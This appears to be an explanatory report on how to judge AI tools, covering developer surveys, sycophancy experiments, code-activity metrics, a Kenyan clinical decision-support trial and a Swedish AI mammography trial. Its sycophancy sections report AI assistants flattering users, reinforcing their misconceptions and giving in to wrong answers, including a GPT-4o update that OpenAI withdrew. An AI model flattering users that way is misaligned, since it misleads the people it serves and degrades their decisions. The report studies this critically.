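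Large time savings are easier to remember than small losses. One developer who used AI with an unfamiliar tool estimated that it saved him three hours. Much of the time lost to AI came in smaller pieces. In the recordings, developers spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output and 4% waiting for it. Another developer did remember a large loss, of at least an hour wasted on an attempt that he then threw away. But users can't account for errors they don't notice. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues, 2025), novices debugged machine-learning programs with AI help. A highly agreeable assistant reinforced their misconceptions and worsened their results, and most of them didn't notice how agreeable it was. This is only indirect evidence about experts, who should notice more.

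Finally, surveys of a tool's users can overstate its usefulness because people who dislike it tend to stop using it. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) reports an experiment on everyday economic decisions in which people who used AI at least weekly rated their conversations with it 0.43 standard deviations more useful than less frequent users did. A survey of regular users alone would have made the same chatbots look more useful. Low response rates can also skew a survey, since only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and those with good experiences may have been the keenest to do so. In a trial, self-selection can instead make a tool look less useful, because enthusiasts may stay away, as they did in METR's second experiment.

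### Do people rate flattering answers as better?

AI assistants often agree with users, praise them or avoid contradicting them, which researchers call sycophancy. If users give sycophantic assistants higher ratings, an approval score partly measures how agreeable the assistant is.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested this in three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a dispute in which online readers had judged them to be in the wrong. In the third, participants discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot. When the AI took their side, participants rated its answers 9% to 15% higher in quality and trusted it more. They also became surer that they were right and less willing to apologise. Nobody knew who was right in the real conflicts, so the imagined ones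 give clearer evidence that people preferred worse advice.

Those experiments compared an assistant that backed the user with one that disapproved, and had no neutral version. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, gave one model four sets of instructions, ranging from putting accuracy first to agreeing with almost everything. When a user repeatedly pushed a wrong answer, the version that put accuracy first ended with 82% correct, the ordinary version with 60%, and the most flattering with 9%. Then 200 people each discussed policy questions with one version. Satisfaction averaged 3.76 out of 5 with the most accurate version and 4.41 with the ordinary one, and people also trusted the most accurate version less. In a separate task, 198 people revised emails with feedback from the AI, and an AI grader rated the final emails about equally good whichever version they had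 used.

The people who gave those ratings had not seen the accuracy tests, so they did not knowingly choose an unreliable assistant. They may have disliked its tone. They also did not prefer the flattering versions to the ordinary one. *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) similarly reports that ratings improved as answers went from critical to neutral or supportive, then fell when answers became sycophantic.

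Conlon and Schwardmann found stronger evidence that users don't always want more flattery. Their 1,500 participants said which way they were leaning on each decision, then talked to an AI about some of the decisions before choosing. When the researchers made the AI more flattering, participants found it less useful and less enjoyable. The ordinary version was already biased, since 62% of the considerations it raised favoured the user's first inclination. It still improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations on questions with a correct answer, and it brought people with opposite inclinations closer together, although 82% of the 249 researchers who forecast the result had expected it to push them further apart.

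These results are consistent if people like moderate agreement and dislike both bluntness and gushing. An agreeable assistant can still be informative, so a high rating doesn't count against it. But comparing two assistants by their ratings can mislead, because the blunter one may be rated lower even if it is more accurate. These experiments recruited members of the public, and the effect on doctors or judges working in their own field could be smaller. Warning people may not be enough to protect them. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), labels changed what people thought of a flattering chatbot but didn't change its effect on them.

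### What impressions are good for

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT's GPT-4o model noticeably more sycophantic, and began to withdraw it within days. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that users who tried the update before its release had seemed to like it and that automated tests had looked good, but some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. The testers' concern proved to be warranted, but OpenAI had relied on the user feedback and the automated tests. It later called this the wrong decision.

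Users can often identify faults that researchers can't infer from an outcome figure. Developers in the first METR trial complained that the AI changed unrelated parts of a file and did not know the unwritten conventions of their projects. The researchers drew possible reasons for the slowdown from those comments, and a toolmaker could use them to decide what to fix. In the second experiment, METR had to ask participants to find out that they were withholding tasks. Without their answers, the 4% figure would have looked like a fair estimate of a small benefit.

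Users' reports also help in understanding disuse and accidents. A log may show that half the doctors in a hospital ignore an assistant, but the doctors have to explain whether it is slow, wrong or badly placed on the screen. A report of a dangerous recommendation deserves investigation even if every other user is satisfied. But such reports are a poor way to estimate how often errors happen, because people report only the errors they notice and have time to describe.

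METR still considers questionnaires useful because they are cheap and can reach many kinds of work that no trial covers. It recommends asking about the value of the work instead of its speed, and prioritizing answers from managers or people who study productivity over those from users. It would also like to survey the same people repeatedly to compare their forecasts with their later reports. This would expose some careless answers, but it could miss people who overestimate a tool's benefit every year, because their forecasts and reports would be consistent.

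### Counting activity instead of results

An organisation that distrusts its users' opinions may use computer logs to count what they produce. These counts are objective, but they measure activity, which AI can increase far more than the results people want. Kwa (2026), in a note for METR, discusses a report by the AI company Anthropic that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa argues that this does not mean they did eight times as much research, since coding is only part of the job. Kwa estimates that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' output, assuming the new code was as good and as concise as the old. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions and conclusion.

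Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, examined whether the gains in writing code led to more released software. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. For each developer who adopted an AI tool, they found one who had been similarly active in the same calendar week a year earlier, and compared what the two did next. Tools that complete code as the programmer types raised the number of recorded code changes by 40%. Adding interactive agents brought the increase to 140%, and adding autonomous agents brought it to 180%. Releases of finished software rose by only 30%.

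The contrast between 180% and 30% slightly exaggerates the gap. Eastwood explains in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, written for the MIT Sloan School of Management, that the researchers did not calculate autonomous agents' effect on releases because these agents can't release software directly. The fairer comparison is between 140% and 30%, which is still a large difference. Lines of code would have been a worse measure, since the completion tools alone raised that count by 228% but releases by 10%.

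Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinkage to the stages that still depend on people, such as reviewing changes and preparing a release. If those people work no faster, extra code waits for them. Developers chose when to adopt AI, and some may have done so just as they started a busy project, which would inflate all the estimates. The researchers reduced this risk by matching developers on their activity over the previous 12 weeks and checking that the same method showed no comparable jump after people adopted non-AI coding tools.

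Released software also needs users. On four large app marketplaces, the researchers found more new apps from mid-2025 onwards, but no increase in total use of new apps during their first three months. A growing share of new apps failed to attract even a modest audience. The apps may have been poor, or good ones may have been slow to find users, but it isn't possible to tell which from the data.

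## Kenya: better clinical notes without a detected change in treatment failure

Unlike the health workers in Kano, whose plans nobody carried out, clinicians at Penda Health used an AI assistant while treating their own patients, so researchers could find out how those patients fared. Penda runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, and its assistant, AI Consult, was evaluated twice in 2025. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reported fewer errors in diagnosis and treatment when clinicians had the tool. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), a randomized trial, again found better notes but did not detect a change in how often treatment failed.

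### How AI Consult works

Most of Penda's clinicians are clinical officers, who train for about three years and see patients without a doctor present. The first version of AI Consult, introduced in February 2024, gave advice when a clinician pressed a button. Clinicians rated 31% of its responses, and 99.5% of those ratings were positive (Obong'o, Njenga and colleagues, 2026, *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns*).

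The effect on their notes was smaller. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) reviewed 1,469 visits from that period and found that the advice led to no change in the notes in 62% of them. The AI made a potentially harmful recommendation in 115 visits, and clinicians adopted at least part of it in 67 of those. In 118 visits, the final notes fully removed a risk present in the clinician's first draft.

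Penda rebuilt the tool in January 2025 so that clinicians no longer had to ask for help. Whenever a clinician finishes typing in an important field, such as the diagnosis, the record system sends the notes to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that has since been superseded. A green tick means the model found no problem, and a yellow bell offers advice the clinician may ignore. A red alert opens a window that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing, but the clinician still makes every decision.

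### The 2025 study: fewer errors in the notes

Penda switched the new version on for a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics, from 30 January to 18 April 2025. Visits counted towards the AI group if every clinician who saw the patient had the tool. The headline total of 39,849 visits seems to be a slip, because the two groups in the paper, 20,589 and 18,990, add up to 39,579. OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) gives the first group as 20,859, with two digits swapped.

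The researchers gave the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits to 108 physicians, who did not know the study concerned an AI tool. The physicians rated the patient's history, the tests, the diagnosis and the treatment from 1 to 5, and a score of 1 or 2 counted as an error. From March onwards, the AI group had 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The tool prevented one diagnostic error for every 18 visits and one treatment error for every 14, which implies diagnostic errors fell from about 35% of visits to 29%, and treatment errors from about 57% to 49%.

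Two physicians rated some of the same visits and often disagreed. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.23 on whether there was a diagnostic error and 0.22 on whether there was a treatment error. Random disagreement like this usually makes a real difference harder to detect and seldom creates a false one. A bias in favour of fuller notes is more worrying. By the end of the study, the typical note was 600 characters long in the AI group and 490 in the other, partly because the tool asked for missing details. Fuller notes don't prove that patients received more thorough care, which is why Abaluck and colleagues had physicians examine the patients in Nigeria.

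The benefit was even larger with AI graders, and GPT-4.1 found 22% fewer treatment errors in the AI group. Korom and colleagues suggest that this may be an example of Goodhart's law, by which a measure becomes less reliable once people try to score better on it. One language model had been prompting the clinicians to fix their notes, and another then graded those notes.

The study also measured the effect of the software combined with coaching. Penda ran the tool invisibly for clinicians in the other group to see which alerts they would have received. In the first month, both groups finished 35% to 40% of visits with a red alert unresolved, so clinicians who could see the alerts were mostly ignoring them. Penda then appointed enthusiastic colleagues as coaches and told clinicians how they compared with their peers. The share of visits with an unresolved red alert fell to 20% in the AI group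 and stayed near 40% in the other. Treatment errors were only 4% lower in the AI group in the first month, a difference that chance could explain. The 13% reduction came with the coaching, which might have improved care or note-taking by itself.

All 36 clinicians in the AI group who answered a survey said the tool improved their care, and three-quarters said it did so substantially, but another 21 did not answer. Patients' reported recovery did not clearly differ between the two groups. When Penda telephoned patients about a week later, 3.8% in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they were not feeling better, but the researchers had answers for fewer than four in ten patients.

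Patients' behaviour can also be a poor guide to the quality of a decision. Patients whose clinician had prescribed a medicine that the physicians judged inappropriate were less likely to seek care elsewhere (7.9%) than those who had received only appropriate medicines (12.3%). The first group may have been content because they got the drug they wanted.

OpenAI paid for the study, employed several of its researchers and selected the physicians who rated the notes. A second evaluation with more independent funding and a better measure of patient outcomes would therefore be useful.

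### The 2026 trial: who got the tool, and what counted as failure

The trial began four days after the first study ended and ran from 22 April to 16 July 2025. The Gates Foundation funded it, and OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice. The researchers randomly assigned 52 clinical officers to use AI Consult and 51 to work without it, and enrolled 9,691 patients.

The researchers randomized clinicians instead of patients because clinicians learn from the tool. An officer who sees an alert about a drug in the morning will still remember it when treating a patient without the tool in the afternoon. In the 2025 study, the share of AI-group visits in which the first alert was red fell from 45% to 35%, so officers seemed to be avoiding problems before the tool flagged them.

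Lessons can spread between colleagues in the same clinic even when clinicians are randomized. One clinician in the 2025 study thought the improved notes had had "a ripple effect on non users of AI". Many officers in the control group had also probably used AI Consult before, either in the earlier study or in 2024, when clinicians across the network had access to the first version. If they remembered what they learned from it, the trial compared officers using the tool with officers who had already gained part of its benefit. Both kinds of spillover would make the tool look less useful than it is.

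Research assistants telephoned patients 3 and 14 days after the visit without knowing the patients' groups. Treatment failure meant that a patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or suffered a safety problem, ranging from an inappropriate prescription to death. Two physicians from a panel of six judged each reported event, also without knowing the patient's group.

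The table gives results as odds ratios. The odds of failure are the number of patients whose treatment failed divided by the number whose treatment did not, and the odds ratio is the odds with the tool divided by the odds without it. A ratio below 1 means the event was less common with the tool. The researchers adjusted the ratios for differences between clinics and between clinicians.

| Measure | With AI Consult | Without | Adjusted odds ratio (95% interval) |
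|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment failure within 14 days | 102 of 4,693 (2.2%) | 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) | 0.77 (0.55 to 1.08) |
| Hospitalization or death | 14 (0.3%) | 17 (0.4%) | 0.77 (0.30 to 1.94) |
| Higher rating for the recorded diagnosis | – | – | 1.74 (1.28 to 2.36) |
| Higher rating for the recorded treatment plan | – | – | 1.71 (1.25 to 2.34) |
| High patient satisfaction | median 4 out of 5 | median 4 out of 5 | 1.02 (0.70 to 1.49) |
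| Correct antibiotic use in patients with fever | 61 of 145 (42%) | 79 of 170 (46%) | 0.86 (0.48 to 1.55) |
| New diagnosis of high blood pressure | 132 of 2,799 (4.7%) | 153 of 2,783 (5.5%) | 0.85 (0.67 to 1.08) |

The analysis left out 560 visits in which the patient saw more than one officer. Agweyu and colleagues describe it as intention-to-treat, but a strict intention-to-treat analysis would have kept those patients. Difficult cases may be the most likely to need a second officer.

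The physician panel read 2,000 sets of notes and rated the treatment plans better in the AI group. But checks on particular decisions, such as whether feverish patients received the right antibiotics or malnourished children saw a nutritionist, found no improvement. Some of these checks covered so few patients that they could have missed a large improvement. The notes may also have improved more than the decisions did, since the record system helped officers copy the AI's suggestions into their notes. The University of Birmingham's headline, *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, is therefore stronger than the evidence supports.

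One sign that officers with the tool prescribed differently is that spending on antibiotics was 15 cents per patient lower in the AI group, with an interval from 4 to 25 cents. The researchers thought of this comparison after the trial, and they suggest that officers may have chosen cheaper antibiotics. The AI cost 4 cents per patient, not counting the cost of building and maintaining the system.

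### Sound alerts that officers often did not follow

The panel also reviewed 1,000 red alerts. It judged the advice definitely safe and appropriate in 494 cases and mostly so in 424. It judged the advice neutral in 40 cases, somewhat unsafe or inappropriate in 31, and clearly unsafe or inappropriate in 11. The officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel thought the officer's response to the advice was justified in only 284 cases.

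If the panel was right, the tool often gave good advice that had too little effect. That could help explain why patients did no better, particularly since the trial added no incentives for officers to use the tool. But the officers, unlike the panel, had met the patients, so they may have been right to reject some of the advice. The review covered only alerts that appeared, so it can't show how many serious problems the AI missed.

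### Why the raw and adjusted results point in opposite directions

Treatment failed slightly more often in the AI group. The raw odds ratio is (102 ÷ 4,591) ÷ (94 ÷ 4,560), or about 1.08. But the adjusted odds ratio is 0.77, which corresponds to about five fewer failures per 1,000 patients in the AI group.

The most likely reason is that the two groups were spread unevenly across clinics. In the 2025 study, Penda split the clinicians evenly within each clinic, but Agweyu and colleagues describe no such step. The Zimmerman clinic had 1,088 patients in the AI group and 401 in the control group, Pipeline had 90 and 585, and Kawangware had 329 and 24. If treatment fails more often at some clinics, perhaps because their patients are sicker, the group with more patients there will look worse regardless of the tool's effect.

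A hypothetical example with two clinics shows how this can reverse a result:

| | Clinic A | Clinic B | Both clinics |
|---|---|---|---|
| **With the tool** | 72 failures in 3,000 (2.4%) | 8 in 1,000 (0.8%) | 80 in 4,000 (2.0%) |
| **Without the tool** | 45 failures in 1,500 (3.0%) | 25 in 2,500 (1.0%) | 70 in 4,000 (1.75%) |

The tool reduces failures by a fifth in each clinic, but the combined figures make it look harmful because most patients treated with it attended the clinic with the higher failure rate. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. The trial's model accounts for this by giving each clinic and each clinician a separate underlying failure rate, then estimating the tool's effect relative to those rates.

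For this trial, the adjusted estimate is the better one, but it depends on the statistical model. There were only 196 failures among 103 officers, about two each, so a few officers with unusual results could also have contributed to the reversal. The article doesn't explain why the direction changed or list the failures at each clinic so that readers could check. It reports that the estimates favoured the tool in 14 of the 16 clinics, but this is weaker evidence than it appears because the method pulls uncertain estimates for single clinics towards the overall average.

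NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* did not make this distinction when it reported a "23% decrease in treatment failures", which was not statistically significant. The figure comes from the adjusted odds ratio, although the AI group had eight more failures than the other group.

### How many patients would be enough?

The researchers designed the trial to detect a drop in treatment failures from 2% to 1%. The control group's failure rate was 2.0%, as planned, although the researchers later wrote that failures had been rarer than expected. They were optimistic in assuming that an assistant could prevent half of all failures.

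A smaller benefit takes many more patients to detect. The usual formula for comparing two proportions is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²,

where *n* is the number of patients in each group, *p*₁ is the failure rate without the tool and *p*₂ is the rate with it. The value 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%. The value 0.84 gives the trial 80% power, which is an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it is real. To detect a fall from 2.0% to 1.5%,

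*n* = 7.85 × (0.0196 + 0.0148) ÷ 0.000025 ≈ 10,800.

This assumes that every patient provides independent information. Patients who see the same clinician are exposed to the same habits, so a clinician's ninetieth patient adds less information than the first. To allow for this, statisticians multiply *n* by the design effect,

1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*,

where *m* is the number of patients per clinician and *r* is the correlation between the outcomes of patients who share one. With 91 patients per clinician and a correlation of 0.01, the design effect is 1.9, and each group needs about 20,500 patients and 225 clinicians. The trial had about 4,700 patients and 51 or 52 clinicians in each. Even with the lower design effect of 1.5 that the researchers assumed, it had only about one chance in three of detecting a fall to 1.5%.

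A larger trial would need other clinics as well as more time. With a correlation of 0.01, 51 clinicians can never provide more information than 51 ÷ 0.01 = 5,100 independent patients, however many patients they see. The researchers' own assumptions imply a correlation of about 0.006 and a ceiling of about 9,000, which is still short of 10,800.

Differences in hospitalizations and deaths are even harder to detect because these events are rare. Agweyu and colleagues report simulations by two outside academics in which detecting a modest difference would take more than 100,000 patients. The formula gives a similar total of about 120,000 patients, or 60,000 per group, to detect a reduction of a quarter from the control group's 0.37% rate of death or hospitalization, before allowing for clustering. The researchers decided not to extend the trial.

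### No effect, or no detected effect?

The trial's abstract concludes that AI assistance "did not reduce treatment failure". The discussion section correctly leaves open the possibility of a small benefit. The trial would probably have detected a large effect but not a small one, so the lack of a detected effect is evidence only against a large one. Halving failures would correspond to an odds ratio of about 0.49, which is outside the interval of 0.55 to 1.08, so a benefit that large is unlikely.

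To show that the tool makes no practical difference, researchers would have to set in advance the largest difference they would consider unimportant, then obtain an interval wholly within that limit. This trial would not meet a limit of two failures per 1,000 patients in either direction, because its adjusted interval runs from 13 fewer failures to 1 more. The reassurance about harm also depends on the adjustment, since the raw difference is 1.5 more failures per 1,000, with an interval from about 4 fewer to 7 more even before allowing for clustering.

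If AI Consult prevents 13% of treatment errors, as the 2025 study suggests, and every treatment failure results from such an error, failures would also fall by about 13%, from 20 per 1,000 patients to 17.5. Many failures must have other causes, so the true benefit would probably be smaller, unless the tool is especially good at preventing the most dangerous errors. The trial's central estimate of five fewer failures per 1,000 therefore seems larger than the tool's real effect. Detecting a reduction of 2.5 failures per 1,000 would take about 46,000 patients per group before allowing for clustering.

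This is a consequence of the conditions that primary care treats. Physicians found treatment errors in about half of the visits in the 2025 study, but in the trial, treatment failed for only one patient in fifty. Alastair Denniston, one of the trial's researchers, points out in the University of Birmingham statement that many patients have conditions that get better without much help.

The 14-day follow-up could also have missed benefits that take longer to appear. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer, told NPR that a yellow alert led her to listen to the heart of a four-month-old boy she had thought just had a cold. She heard a murmur, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect. She believes she would otherwise have sent him home. She or a colleague might have found the defect at another visit, but finding it early could matter a great deal to the child without affecting his health in the next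 two weeks.

The trial offers little support for a delayed benefit in more common long-term conditions. Treating high blood pressure can prevent strokes years later, but only if clinicians diagnose it and start treatment. Officers with AI Consult made slightly fewer new diagnoses and started treatment for 17% of the patients they diagnosed, compared with 24% in the control group. Chance could explain both differences, but neither suggests that a longer follow-up would have found fewer strokes in the AI Consult group.

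The trial makes a large benefit within two weeks hard to believe, but a small short-term benefit and no benefit both remain plausible. The fall in rated errors and the adjusted estimate suggest a small benefit. However, prescribing did not change and the officers often failed to follow the alerts, which suggests no benefit.

### Are better notes a benefit in themselves?

Patients at Penda sometimes see a second clinician when a shift changes, and a fuller record could save that clinician from repeating questions or missing an allergy. Managers also use notes to check the quality of care. If AI Consult improves records for 4 cents a visit, a clinic might reasonably want it for that reason alone. But neither study tested whether the next clinician made better decisions with the improved notes.

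Better notes may also take longer to write. In the 2025 study, the typical visit lasted 16.4 minutes in the AI group and 13.0 in the other group, a difference that would matter in a busy clinic. In the trial, the median visit lasted 11 minutes in both groups, so the extra time may not be inevitable.

Good notes tend to accompany good care. In the safety review of the tool's first version, physicians had safety concerns about 14% of the cases with high-quality notes and 63% of those with totally inadequate notes. But the same physicians judged both the notes and the safety of the care, and a careful clinician is likely to write good notes and provide safe care. Prompting a less careful clinician to write more will make the patient safer only if it also changes what the clinician asks, tests or prescribes.

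## Mammography in Sweden: a trial that counted the cancers screening missed

The Kenyan trial was too small to detect a modest benefit to patients. A Swedish trial of AI in breast screening enrolled more than ten times as many people and followed them for two years, long enough for many of the cancers screening had missed to be diagnosed. With AI, radiologists found 29% more cancers and did 44% less reading. The number of missed cancers probably did not rise by much and may have fallen, but the results don't establish the 12% fall described in many reports.

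### An earlier aid that did not help

Screening mammography uses X-rays to look for breast cancer in women without symptoms. In 1998 US regulators approved computer-aided detection, software that marks suspicious areas on a mammogram for the radiologist to check. Early studies had mostly tested whether the software could mark cancers on selected images. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015) reports that radiologists used the software for fewer than 5% of US screening mammograms in 2001. Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, began paying more for it in 2002, and by 2008 they used it for 74% of Medicare patients' screening mammograms.

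Lehman and colleagues compared 495,818 mammograms that radiologists read with the software to 129,807 that they read without it. Sensitivity, the share of cancers that the reader catches, was 85.3% with the software and 87.3% without. Specificity, the share of women without cancer whom the reader correctly clears, was 91.6% with the software and 91.4% without. Radiologists found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 mammograms either way. Even by the most optimistic estimate of the software's benefit, a radiologist would have had to dismiss 2,000 to 4,000 false marks for every extra cancer found.

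The comparison wasn't randomized, so it could have missed a small benefit. But the software cost more than $400 million a year, and there was little evidence that it helped women. Its failure doesn't mean that current AI will fail too, but it shows how widely an aid can spread because it is accurate on test images.

### How the Swedish trial worked

In European screening programmes, two radiologists usually read each mammogram. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) tested whether AI could replace much of the second reading. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) describe the method in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women at four sites in southwest Sweden to screening with AI or to the usual reading by two radiologists without AI.

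In the AI group, a commercial system named Transpara gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the mammograms with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10, which made up 7.2% of the total. For scores of 8 and above, the system also marked suspicious areas. Radiologists could see the score from the start but were told to display the marks only after looking through the images themselves. The system flagged roughly the riskiest 1% of mammograms, and radiologists were supposed to recall those women for further tests unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. Radiologists recalled only 39% of these women, so they were not deferring to the AI.

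The same 16 radiologists read for both groups, and each rolled a die before a session to decide which group's mammograms to read. The women did not know their group, but the radiologists did, which might have affected how carefully they read. The software failed on 342 mammograms in the AI group, so radiologists read those the usual way. The researchers still counted these women in the AI group, following the intention-to-treat principle.

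*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026) reports the trial's main result, the number of cancers found only after screening. The table also includes the earlier results on detection and workload.

| Measure | With AI | Two readers without AI | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 | – |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) | 1.29 (1.09 to 1.51) |
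| Women recalled who did not have cancer | 772 | 765 | 1.01 (0.91 to 1.11) |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 | 0.56 |
| Interval cancers | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) | 0.88 (0.65 to 1.18) |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% | – |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% | – |

### Why count the cancers that screening missed?

A biopsy can show whether a woman recalled from screening has cancer, but women whose mammograms look normal don't have biopsies. This selective labels problem means nobody knows at the time how many cancers the radiologists missed. Doctors find some of those cancers later as interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnose before the next screening round, or within two years if no further round is due. The diagnosis comes from a pathology laboratory and doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the mammogram.

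Some interval cancers occur without any mistake by a radiologist. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025) had radiologists review the screening mammograms of 119 women in Switzerland who later developed interval cancers. The radiologists saw signs of cancer in 31% of cases and nothing suspicious in the other 69%. Some tumours grow quickly between screenings, and dense breast tissue hides others. Many interval cancers would occur even if radiologists read every mammogram perfectly, which limits how far any reading aid can lower the rate.

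The number of cancers found at screening can rise without helping anyone, because some cancers grow so slowly that they would never cause symptoms in the woman's lifetime. Finding one is overdiagnosis, and it can lead to surgery and other treatment that she did not need. Treating her is a false positive when judged by the baseline outcome, because she would have come to no harm without treatment. But the trial counts the detection as a success, because the pathologist sees a real cancer.

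Because MASAI randomized the women, about the same number in each group should have had breast cancer. Cancers found at screening and interval cancers together came to 420 in the AI group and 355 in the other. If the AI had only caught cancers that would otherwise have surfaced within two years, its 76 extra detections would have come with about 76 fewer interval cancers, but there were only 11 fewer. Chance may explain part of the gap. The rest must be cancers that would have surfaced later, in which case finding them early may have helped, or would never have surfaced. Telling the two apart would take many years of follow-up, because the next round of screening might have found either kind.

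The types of cancer offer some clues about overdiagnosis. Of the 76 extra cancers, 23 were in situ, meaning that they had not spread into the surrounding tissue. Hernström and colleagues find it reassuring that the number of low-grade in situ cancers of the milk ducts, a common source of overdiagnosis, did not increase. The AI group also had 16 triple-negative cancers, an aggressive type, compared with 6 in the other group. However, 33 of the 53 extra invasive cancers were grade I cancers, which tend to grow slowly. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, interprets the small, invasive tumours as a sign of real benefit rather than overdiagnosis. That may be right for most of them, but we can't tell from a tumour's type how it would have developed if nobody had found it.

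Overdiagnosis also affects sensitivity, which the trial calculated as

cancers found at screening ÷ (cancers found at screening + interval cancers).

This gives a sensitivity of 338 ÷ 420 = 80.5% with AI and 262 ÷ 355 = 73.8% without. If the AI group had also had 93 interval cancers, its sensitivity would still have been 338 ÷ 431 = 78.4%. More than two-thirds of the improvement would therefore have appeared even if the AI had not prevented any interval cancers.

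### What "non-inferior" means

The trial's main purpose was to test whether radiologists could do much less reading without missing many more cancers, not to prove that AI reduces interval cancers. This calls for a non-inferiority trial. Researchers set a margin in advance, as they do when testing for no practical difference, but the confidence interval only has to exclude results worse than that margin.

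MASAI's non-inferiority margin was a 20% increase in the interval cancer rate, or a ratio of 1.20. The upper limit of the confidence interval was 1.18, so the AI workflow narrowly passed. This is a stronger conclusion than the Kenyan trial's failure to detect a difference.

Choosing the margin is a value judgement, as is deciding how much weight to give a false positive. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* gives the difference as 0.21 fewer interval cancers per 1,000 women, with an interval from 0.70 fewer to 0.28 more. At the upper end of that interval, the AI workflow would leave about three more interval cancers per 10,000 women. A health service short of radiologists may well accept that risk in return for 44% fewer readings. One with plenty might insist on a margin of 10%, which the AI workflow would not have met.

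### Did AI reduce interval cancers by 12%?

Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reported "12 per cent fewer interval cancers". The figure is accurate for the trial itself, where 82 women in the AI group and 93 in the other group had interval cancers, but it is not a reliable estimate of AI's effect. The confidence interval runs from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase, and if AI made no difference, chance would still produce a gap at least this large in about four trials out of ten.

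Other reports went further. The ASCO Post's headline, *Randomized Trial Shows AI-Supported Mammography Improves Sensitivity and Lowers Interval Cancer Rate*, presents the reduction as a finding. Hall (2026), in *Leading Breast Radiologists Discuss the Recent Lancet Study on AI*, wrote of "significant decreases", but the reduction was not statistically significant. The trial's own researchers acknowledged that the study "was not powered to show superiority", as quoted by Hall (2026) in *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact*. By the formula used for the Kenyan trial, a study would need more than half a million women in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true reduction of 12%.

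The most dangerous interval cancers also seemed less common with AI. There were 75 invasive cancers with AI and 89 without it, 38 larger than two centimetres compared with 48, and 43 of the more aggressive invasive types compared with 59. A real reduction in aggressive cancers would matter more than the total. But chance could plausibly explain even the largest gap, 16 cancers, and the three counts are not independent evidence because they include many of the same tumours.

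### Better reading or a better workflow?

MASAI compared two ways of organizing a screening service. In one, two radiologists read each mammogram without AI. In the other, usually one radiologist read it, knowing the AI's score and able to see its marks on the riskier images. The trial can't show how much the reduction in readers, the score and the marks each contributed to the results.

The marks may have drawn attention to tumours that the radiologist had overlooked. The scores could have helped even without the marks. Hernström and colleagues wanted the scores to make radiologists more alert when cancer was likely and slower to recall women when it was not. The instruction to recall most women in the top 1% may also have increased detection. To isolate the effect of the marks, researchers would have to vary them while keeping the scores, the instructions and the number of readers the same.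 Experiments in which radiologists read images with and without AI predictions come closer to isolating how the predictions affect their judgement, but these experiments usually take place outside routine care.

Some evidence suggests that the arrangement matters. Hernström and colleagues cite studies from Sweden and Hungary that fitted AI into the reading process in other ways and found only 4% to 5% more cancers than two readers did. Those studies also used different software, so the workflow may not fully explain the smaller gain.

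A screening service that already uses two readers can adopt the same workflow without knowing which part of it worked. In the United States, however, one radiologist usually reads each mammogram, as the radiologist Amy Patel pointed out to Hall, so there is usually no second reading for AI to eliminate. MASAI also had no group in which a single radiologist worked without AI. American services therefore can't assume the same gain in detection or the same reduction in work.

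### Deaths and later screening rounds

MASAI measured the interval cancer rate, not whether fewer women died. Live Science's *'A second set of eyes'* reported that AI had been shown for the first time to improve the outcomes of patients with breast cancer. Kristina Lång, who led the trial, told Live Science that the interval cancer rate is "a very good surrogate measure of breast cancer mortality". Researchers use a surrogate when the outcome they care about would take too long to measure. Without one, trials of cancer screening can last for decades, as Webb, Berg and colleagues (2024) note in *Considerations for using potential surrogate endpoints in cancer screening trials*.

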